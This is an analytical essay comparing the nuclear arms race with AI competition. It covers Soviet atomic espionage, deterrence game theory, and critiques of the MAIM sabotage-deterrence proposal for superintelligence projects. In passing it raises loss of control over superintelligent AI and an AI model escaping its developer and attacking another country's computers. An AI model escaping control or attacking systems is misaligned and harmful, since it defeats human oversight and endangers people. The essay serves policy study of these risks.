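The monopoly didn't prevent the blockade or loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. It also gave the Soviet Union a powerful reason to catch up. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, because it didn't want to look weak.

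Being first to the bomb did not win the United States everything. It had a four-year lead, eight times the six-month lead in the running example, and never came close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Its arsenal kept growing after the monopoly ended, to a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, so more warheads couldn't restore the advantage the United States had held during its monopoly.

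This is only one case, though, and the leader was unusually reluctant to use its advantage. Stalin or Hitler might have behaved very differently with the only bombs in the world. The American arsenal also grew slowly, from two bombs to 170 in four years, whereas an AI developer can copy a finished model immediately and run as many copies as its chips allow. An AI leader might therefore have much more to use during a six-month lead than the United States had during its first two years with the bomb.

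### What the spies passed on

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British delegation. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he admitted that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942 but refused to reveal some aspects of that work.

Fuchs knew about both making the explosive material and designing the bomb. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) describes how Fuchs helped design a plant for enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he worked on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains in the comments on *Why spy?* that Fuchs and the other spies gave the Soviet Union a fairly complete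 understanding of how implosion was supposed to work. Fuchs also passed on early work on the hydrogen bomb.

Carr names three other spies at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist. David Greenglass was a machinist who knew the shapes of the explosive charges. Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019, was a technician who worked on the circuit that set off the detonators. Carr rejects a newspaper's claim that Seborer played a crucial role, because he would have known almost nothing about producing uranium or plutonium.

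Security at Los Alamos limited what some of these people could steal. Technicians received only the information they needed for their tasks, but scientific staff had much wider access, and Fuchs could attend meetings that covered the work of every division. The security service also listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos during the war. An AI company that divides its secrets among small teams would face the same difficulty, because its senior researchers would also need wide access.

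### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of how much time stolen information saved the Soviet bomb project range from six months to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites that range for Fuchs alone, and Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* gives a year or two. Nobody can check these estimates directly, because they are judgements about how long Soviet scientists would have needed without the information. Wellerstein considers the saving hard to quantify because the Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the information and repeated the work themselves.

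Soviet scientists later published the secret record to show how much they had done on their own. They acknowledged that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said they still had many questions to solve themselves. But Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Since Khariton had reason to emphasise his own team's achievement, his statement is good evidence that the help was substantial.

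American forecasts are a weaker guide. In 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the bomb arrived between a few months and about four years earlier than forecast. Espionage may explain part of the difference, but the group may also have underestimated Soviet science.

The spies couldn't supply uranium or the industry to process it. Producing the explosive material was most of the work of making a bomb, and Soviet engineers had to work out most of the process themselves, despite having some stolen information about it. The Soviet Union found uranium at home and in Czechoslovakia, which defeated the American attempt to buy up the supply. It also had help from German specialists, and the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American intelligence traced some of them to a town near Moscow. A stolen bomb design was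 therefore more like a stolen AI training method than like stolen weights, because using it still required uranium plants, just as using a training method requires compute.

If the theft saved one or two years, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1950 or 1951. The United States had 170 bombs when the monopoly ended, 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951. The larger arsenal would have put it in a much stronger position, but nothing in the American record suggests that the government would have used it to attack. The theft shortened the monopoly by between a ninth and a third, but it didn't decide the race because no country was about to win.

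A longer monopoly might still have changed some events. Without a bomb of his own, Stalin might have been less willing to support the North Korean invasion that began the Korean War, ten months after the Soviet test. The timing alone doesn't show that he would have refused.

A victim that learns of a theft may also respond by racing harder. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says it definitely influenced a second order.

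Some scientists argued at the time that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it to everyone. Better-informed generals, including Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought secrecy would delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive, but not prevent it. The Soviet programme better supports Groves's view. The information it obtained saved time, but keeping that information secret would only have delayed the Soviet bomb.

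### How a second strike deters the first

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) required each country to have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, so it didn't begin as soon as both had the bomb. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is the enemy's retaliation with whatever survives. If each side can count on a devastating second strike, neither gains by attacking first.

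Suppose two hostile states, A and B, must each decide whether to strike or hold back. Peace is worth 0 to each. Disarming the other is worth 10, because it removes a dangerous rival, and losing one's cities costs 100. If both strike at once while their weapons are vulnerable, each destroys part of the other's force, and both lose 50. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed:

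| A's choice | Vulnerable weapons, B holds back | Vulnerable weapons, B strikes | Survivable weapons, B holds back | Survivable weapons, B strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Strike | 10 | −50 | −100 | −100 |

When the weapons are vulnerable, A does better by striking whether or not B strikes. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B holds back, and loses 50 instead of 100 if B strikes. B reasons the same way, so both strike and lose 50 each, although both would have preferred peace.

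When the weapons can survive a first strike, A loses its own cities if it attacks a peaceful rival. If B is going to strike anyway, A loses 100 whatever it does, so striking first doesn't help. A therefore has no reason to attack or to fear a pre-emptive attack by B.

The second strike doesn't have to be certain. If p is the chance that B can still retaliate, a first strike is worth this much to A:

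10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is negative whenever p is above about 9 percent. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A's attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and if their fates are independent, the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent. In practice, one failure could disable many missiles at once, for example if the attack destroyed the headquarters that gives the order to fire, so states spread their weapons among silos, aircraft and submarines, and protect their communications.

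This logic has a gap, since a state that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's. The threat works only if the attacker believes the state might retaliate anyway. States make the threat more believable by preparing the weapons and orders in advance, so that an attacker who counts on mercy takes an enormous risk.

### Why defending cities could be dangerous

A missile defence can restore the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and A builds a shield around its cities that can stop ten warheads. If B fires all its missiles first, 90 warheads get through and the shield is nearly useless. But if A attacks first and destroys 90 of B's missiles, the shield can stop the ten that are left.

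B can see this too. It may build more missiles to overwhelm the shield, or plan to launch early in a crisis, before A can destroy them. Either response makes A less safe, even if A built the shield purely for defence.

The effect is the opposite if A uses the same interceptors to protect its missiles. More of the missiles would then survive an attack by B, so B would have less reason to attack, and B could still retaliate against A's cities. So although both uses can be called "security", protecting retaliatory forces made MAD more stable, while many strategists thought that protecting cities would undermine it.

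The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one area each. The treaty banned nationwide defences and systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down in 1976, months after it became fully operational.

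The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying that it needed defences against attacks by terrorists and hostile states with few missiles. Such defences are easier to justify than defences against a large arsenal, because a system that stops ten warheads could be very valuable against a country that has only five. Russia saw the American defences as a threat to its own deterrent, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the withdrawal.

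That response is what the theory predicts, but it isn't a strong test of whether defences make war more likely. American interceptors still can't stop a large Russian attack, so the withdrawal never created the situation that worried the treaty's supporters. Critics of MAD also raised the serious objection that if deterrence failed by accident, a country that had deliberately left its cities undefended would lose people it might have saved.

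### The conditions of MAD and the conditions of AI

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAD works because of features that AI mostly lacks. A nuclear attack, for example, is an unmistakable event, whereas progress towards superintelligence may consist of many small steps with no obvious point at which to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues see a closer parallel, and propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The table compares the conditions that helped MAD with the position of AI in late 2026:

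| Condition | Nuclear weapons under MAD | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible weapons | Satellites can count silos and detect launches | Large data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside them are not |
| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | An attacker can disguise a cyberattack or make it look like another country's |
| Survivable retaliation | Submarines can retaliate after a first strike | Nuclear retaliation remains possible, but nobody knows how well an AI-based response would survive or work |
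| Slow change | New missiles and submarines take years to build | Models improve within months, and an intelligence recursion could be faster |
| Few actors | Two governments held nearly all the weapons | Several companies in two countries are near the frontier, and some publish their weights |
| Separation from civilian use | Warheads have no ordinary civilian use, though reactors and enrichment plants do | The same chips and models can serve hospitals, businesses, spies and armies |

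The lesson about defences is especially hard to apply to AI because its military and civilian uses aren't separate. A government can tell whether its rival is protecting missile silos or cities, but the same data centre might run a country's hospitals and develop its next weapon. A rival that sees guards and thick walls around the data centre can't tell whether they protect the country's ability to withstand an attack or its attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

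Nuclear weapons didn't meet all these conditions at first either. In the early 1950s both countries relied mainly on bombers at airfields that an enemy could attack, and the first American submarine with long-range nuclear missiles didn't go on patrol until 1960. International inspections of civilian reactors came later still. Governments created much of the stability of MAD through engineering and treaties, so AI could still meet conditions that it doesn't meet today. But governments had more than a decade to do this, and neither side gained an overwhelming advantage in that time. During an intelligence recursion, a rival could fall far behind before anyone had agreed on what to inspect.

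## Deterrence by sabotage and the case for staying vulnerable

One proposal for avoiding a race to superintelligence is for rival states to leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state expects that if it tries to dominate the others through AI, they will sabotage its project before it succeeds. This conflicts with the usual security advice, because a state that tries to make its project impossible to attack may provoke an attack.

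### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

A state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superpower would see either outcome as a threat to its survival and would act before finding out which one it faced. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

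The proposal includes an example of an escalation ladder, which runs from spying to open conflict:

| Step | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the developer's communications, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the weights, or secretly disrupts training or equipment |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data centre or a power plant that serves it |
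| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

Starting low on the escalation ladder lets a state show that it is serious while its rival can still back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks.

They claim that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. A state could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The site would be hard to cool and expand, and a rival could sabotage it before it was finished.

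There is much stronger evidence that AI projects are vulnerable than that this vulnerability deters anyone. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis asks why states aren't already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from controls on chip exports. Perhaps no government thinks superintelligence is close enough yet, or perhaps the sabotage is secret.

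Hendrycks and colleagues think states will have to work to maintain deterrence. They want states to agree on the escalation ladder, build large data centres away from cities and keep advanced chips from terrorists. They see the standoff as temporary and hope that states could eventually supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and share the benefits.

### When protection provokes an attack

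Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might publish the weights on principle. They think publication could be much worse than theft by a superpower, because nobody can take back a published model that helps people make biological weapons. But they oppose trying to keep a superpower out, partly because they expect the attempt to fail and partly because it could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent and want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their AI projects.

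An example with invented numbers shows how protection could provoke an attack. Suppose the leader's project has a 50 percent chance of becoming able to dominate the rival, which would mean a loss of 100 for the rival. Sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project for good, but it risks war, which counts as a loss of 30 for the rival. The rival can sabotage the project now or wait to see whether it becomes dangerous.

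If it attacks now, it loses 30 from the attack itself and has a 10 percent chance of losing another 100, so its expected loss is 40. If it waits, there is a 50 percent chance that it never needs to attack. Otherwise it attacks later, losing 30 with a 20 percent chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 50. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 25.

Now suppose the leader is building defences that will cut the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent by the time the danger is clear. A late attack would no longer be worthwhile, so waiting means accepting an even chance of domination:

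| Leader's defences | Rival's expected loss if it attacks now | Rival's expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 |
| Under construction | 40 | 50 |
| Complete | 70 | 50 |

The rival attacks only while the defences are under construction. Completed defences deter it, so hardening can work if the leader gets through the construction period. That period could be long, since the most secure facilities take years to build.

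The rival's choice also depends on how much it would lose if dominated. If that loss were only 40, the rival would lose 34 by attacking during construction and 20 by waiting, so the defences wouldn't provoke an attack. The belief that the winner takes all therefore strengthens the case for extreme security, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack before that security is ready.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

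*America's Superintelligence Project* takes the opposite view and treats American companies' exposure to sabotage as a weakness to fix. Wildeford and Delaney describe a possible full alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would harden its projects, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

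It may also be getting harder to keep out terrorists without hindering states. Three researchers using an AI model reached OpenAI's internal code in 2026, so a company now needs better defences than it once did to stop small groups. Some of those defences will also hinder foreign intelligence services. But they needn't include burying the data centre, which a rival may find much more alarming than better passwords.

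### Theft and sabotage

The escalation ladder lists stealing model weights as a form of covert sabotage. According to an unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, which defends MAIM, this is because stealing the leader's model narrows the gap between the two states, much as damaging the leader's project would.

But theft and sabotage affect the pace of AI progress very differently. In the running example, a rival that steals the leader's weights closes most of the six-month gap at once, and both sides can then continue from the higher level. If the rival instead stops the leader's research for six months, it catches up through its own work, and neither side has moved beyond where the leader is today.

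A state that mainly fears domination might be satisfied with either stealing a rival's AI or sabotaging the rival's project. A state that fears loss of control over AI has reason to prefer sabotage, because after a theft two projects could lose control instead of one.

Companies also need different protections against theft and sabotage. Keeping copies of a model in several places helps a company recover from sabotage but gives a thief more places to steal it from. Limiting outgoing data slows theft but doesn't help against a power cut. A company could therefore protect its weights very well and still be easy to sabotage.

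This combination may be safer than protecting against both. In the example above, suppose the leader blocks theft but leaves its project open to sabotage. The rival expects to lose 25 by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it still waits. Now suppose the leader is building defences against sabotage, but the possibility of theft halves the chance of domination to 25 percent. The rival expects to lose 25 by waiting and 35 by attacking, so it waits. If the leader blocks theft as well, the rival expects to lose 50 by waiting and 40 by attacking, so it attacks.

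In this example the rival attacks only when it is about to lose both options. This suggests that a company could protect its weights without provoking an attack if its rival could still stop the project in an emergency. But the calculation assumes that the rival can see when the project becomes dangerous, and good protection against spies makes that harder.

### Whether states could recognise the danger

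Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They can count chips and data centres, but AI also improves through new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which it had developed for much less than American frontier models cost. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, and in America alone they would have to watch at least a dozen frontier developers, some with several sites.

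Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new model design and do nothing until China had won. Each state also knows the other could attack it by mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

Mistaken attacks could be common even if intelligence services were quite good. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and spies identify 90 percent of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 20 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would raise nine alarms over real bids and 18 over harmless projects. A state that acted on every alarm would attack a harmless project two times out of three.

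Spying can itself cause trouble, because a developer that finds an intruder in its systems can't easily tell whether a foreign government wants to check on its progress, copy its methods, or both. States also have reason to spread false information that understates their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government would face the same choice even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But the number of mistaken attacks also depends on how ready governments are to attack, and MAIM involves preparing to attack. Its proposed inspections could reduce the mistakes, but states would have to agree to them. Until they do, Arnold's objection is a good reason to doubt that MAIM is stable by default.

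### Where to draw the line

A state with good information would still have to decide what justifies an attack. Abecassis argues that a red line (a limit that triggers a response if a rival crosses it) must meet three conditions: the rival can't do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides understand it.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which a state could react, and that a developer could approach the line gradually as AI takes over more of the work. The accelerated progress that Anthropic warned investors about wouldn't cross the line while people still did part of the research, but it isn't obvious which later step would cross it.

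States could draw the line earlier, at the ability to automate research. But a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the line could also cover commercial products. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say states could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something else unless the rival let inspectors in, but states tend to resist that kind of blackmail.

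In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

This comparison only partly answers the objection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With automated research, states may also disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line.

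Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can clarify their limits through talks and that early sabotage can serve as a warning. But covert sabotage works best when it looks like an ordinary fault, and a developer that thinks its equipment has failed won't know it has been warned.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could monitor chip-making and data centres much more easily. But a limit there would prevent advanced AI development altogether, along with some of its benefits, so governments would be much less likely to accept it.

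### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter a determined state. A developer can rebuild a damaged data centre, move its work elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Abecassis notes that a developer can also restore an earlier saved version of its model if it detects interference. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

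Abecassis has also seen the United States and China sabotage each other in strategy games about AI. The sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped AI development. This is weak evidence, because Abecassis saw only a limited number of games and the players' success depends on the rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed today's projects are. Frontier developers depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. They argue that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

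Sabotage might not need to stop a project completely. In the running example, three attacks that each delayed the leader by two months would erase its six-month lead. During a recursion that made research ten times faster, one two-month stoppage would set the leader back by twenty months of progress at today's speed. But if the leader retaliated and delayed its rival by the same amount, the gap would not change. The objection therefore seriously weakens MAIM's claim that malfunction is "assured", but repeated sabotage might still prevent a decisive lead.

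Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a lead would be decisive. If they are right, states have little reason to risk a war over it, and MAIM is less necessary and less credible. But deterrence depends on what governments believe at the time. A government may attack if it wrongly expects a rival to dominate it, and won't threaten anyone if it fails to see a real danger.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

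Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a more basic problem. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. If so, the state may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth V to the state, that sabotage would succeed with probability a, and that failed sabotage does no damage. Let K be whatever the state loses in a successful attack beyond the project itself, such as wasted money or damage to other industries. Continuing is worth:

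(1 − a)V − aK

Giving up is worth 0. If the extra penalty, K, is also 0, the state should continue however likely the sabotage is to succeed. If the chance of successful sabotage, a, is 90 percent, the state should give up only if K is more than a ninth of the project's value, V. That means a penalty of more than 10 for a project worth 90, or more than 1,000 for one worth 9,000.

The threat is therefore weakest in a winner-takes-all race, where the prize is largest. States could make up for this with harsher penalties, but those are the most escalatory options. Abecassis similarly argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, deterrence has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

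Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even if a rival refused to stop. The threat might steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and make it spend money on defences instead of research. If the rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger action.

Slowing a rival would be a benefit, but hardening a data centre is poor evidence that its owner wants to dominate. A company may do it because it fears thieves or because a regulator requires it. China could see the American government's work on data centre security in 2026 as hostile even if the only purpose is to stop spies.

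An attack could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American government said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect this, they won't take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They may be right about who deserves the blame, but a state that believes its own AI project is legitimate will still see an attack on it as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the dangers become clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now,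 most countries see training an AI model as normal and would consider bombing a data centre an act of war.

### What remains of the comparison with MAD

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM works differently from MAD. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, stopping a project before it becomes dangerous. They say the comparison was meant to help explain the idea, and that critics shouldn't expect MAIM to meet all of MAD's conditions. For example, the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

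The concession also removes the main reason MAD was stable: each side could safely wait. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may find that its rival already has superintelligence and that no response will work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

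Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 10 percent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 to justify an attack. The threat of retaliation accounts for 9,000 of that. The paper argues that nothing similar holds back a state racing to build AI, because the winner would dominate everyone else and the loser couldn't strike back. This assumes the prize is decisive, because a loser whose nuclear forces survived could still retaliate.

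The comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also becomes weaker, because the treaty helped each side keep its ability to retaliate, while an agreement not to harden AI projects would keep each side able to attack first. Such an agreement could still be stabilising, because a state that knows it can attack later has less reason to attack now. But it would last only as long as both sides trusted they would see the danger in time.

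Some retaliation would still be possible under MAIM. According to the unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, sabotaging a rival's AI project wouldn't generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A state with a valuable project therefore has something to lose by attacking. This protects the leader more than the follower wants, though a follower that is about to lose the race has less to lose from retaliation.

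The closest precedents for MAIM are attempts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran couldn't respond with nuclear weapons, whereas both the United States and China could. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a better match from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that a powerful state can see a serious threat coming and still decide to accept it.

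### What governments have done

Neither the United States nor China has announced a policy like MAIM. Their talks in 2026 were mostly about keeping people in control of AI. After Trump and Xi discussed AI in May, Gizmodo's *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi* described the talks as broad and generic.

In September the United States and China held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi then visited the White House and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"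 dialogue amid AI tensions*).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The lack of a definition would be a problem for any red line, especially since American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

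The clearest result was an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of it the next day. The agreement could reduce the risk of an AI system starting a war, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. A state could keep to it and still make the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter.

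Bessent also said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the summit left that dispute unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chip controls slow a rival's AI projects without damaging anything, so they serve one of MAIM's purposes. But MAIM is meant to create a balance in which neither side can dominate, while the United States wants to stay ahead. Because the government is also working to improve data centre security, its approach is closer to Wildeford and Delaney's alternative than to MAIM, though it hasn't publicly promised massive retaliation for sabotage.

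The new safety channel could still help. If an American model escaped from its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, officials could explain the escape before China treated the attack as deliberate. They could also ask about a suspicious failure at a data centre, although a government that had caused the failure would probably deny it.

### Inspection as an alternative

States would have less reason to keep each other's AI projects vulnerable if they could check what those projects were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. Chips could report their approximate location, and inspectors could visit data centres. An AI system could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the project was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. States could also install jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence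 to begin with spying and sabotage and later develop into a system of verification and joint control.

Arms control experts have solved similar problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

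Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Fujimoto and Benz say that researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They treat MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, but argue that neither diplomacy nor verification is ready for it. They think it may be too early for a treaty, but countries could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about their military AI research.

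Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could judge what a model can do, which supports Abecassis's proposal to base the limit on computing capacity. But a fixed limit would weaken over time. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the same chips will do after two years what would take eight times as many today. To hold AI at the same level, states would have to halve the limit every eight months, and the agreement could fail at each reduction.

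Inspections could also make better security less alarming. If China knew that a guarded American data centre served only ordinary customers, it would have less reason to worry about the security there. American companies could then protect their models from thieves without appearing to prepare a bid for dominance, and Chinese companies could do the same.

But inspections create new weaknesses. A human inspector could be a spy, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with an AI inspector. A hacker who gained control of a joint off-switch could shut down both countries' projects. Counting chips reveals much less than reading code, so states that distrust each other would probably accept it more readily.

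Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't trust an agreement to slow down unless they can detect and stop violations. This is a good argument for having some way to enforce the agreement, but sabotage isn't the only way. For example, a state that broke the rules could lose access to foreign chips or face trade restrictions. Such penalties might be too slow to stop a recursion already under way, so states would probably still want an off-switch or the ability to sabotage a project as a last resort.
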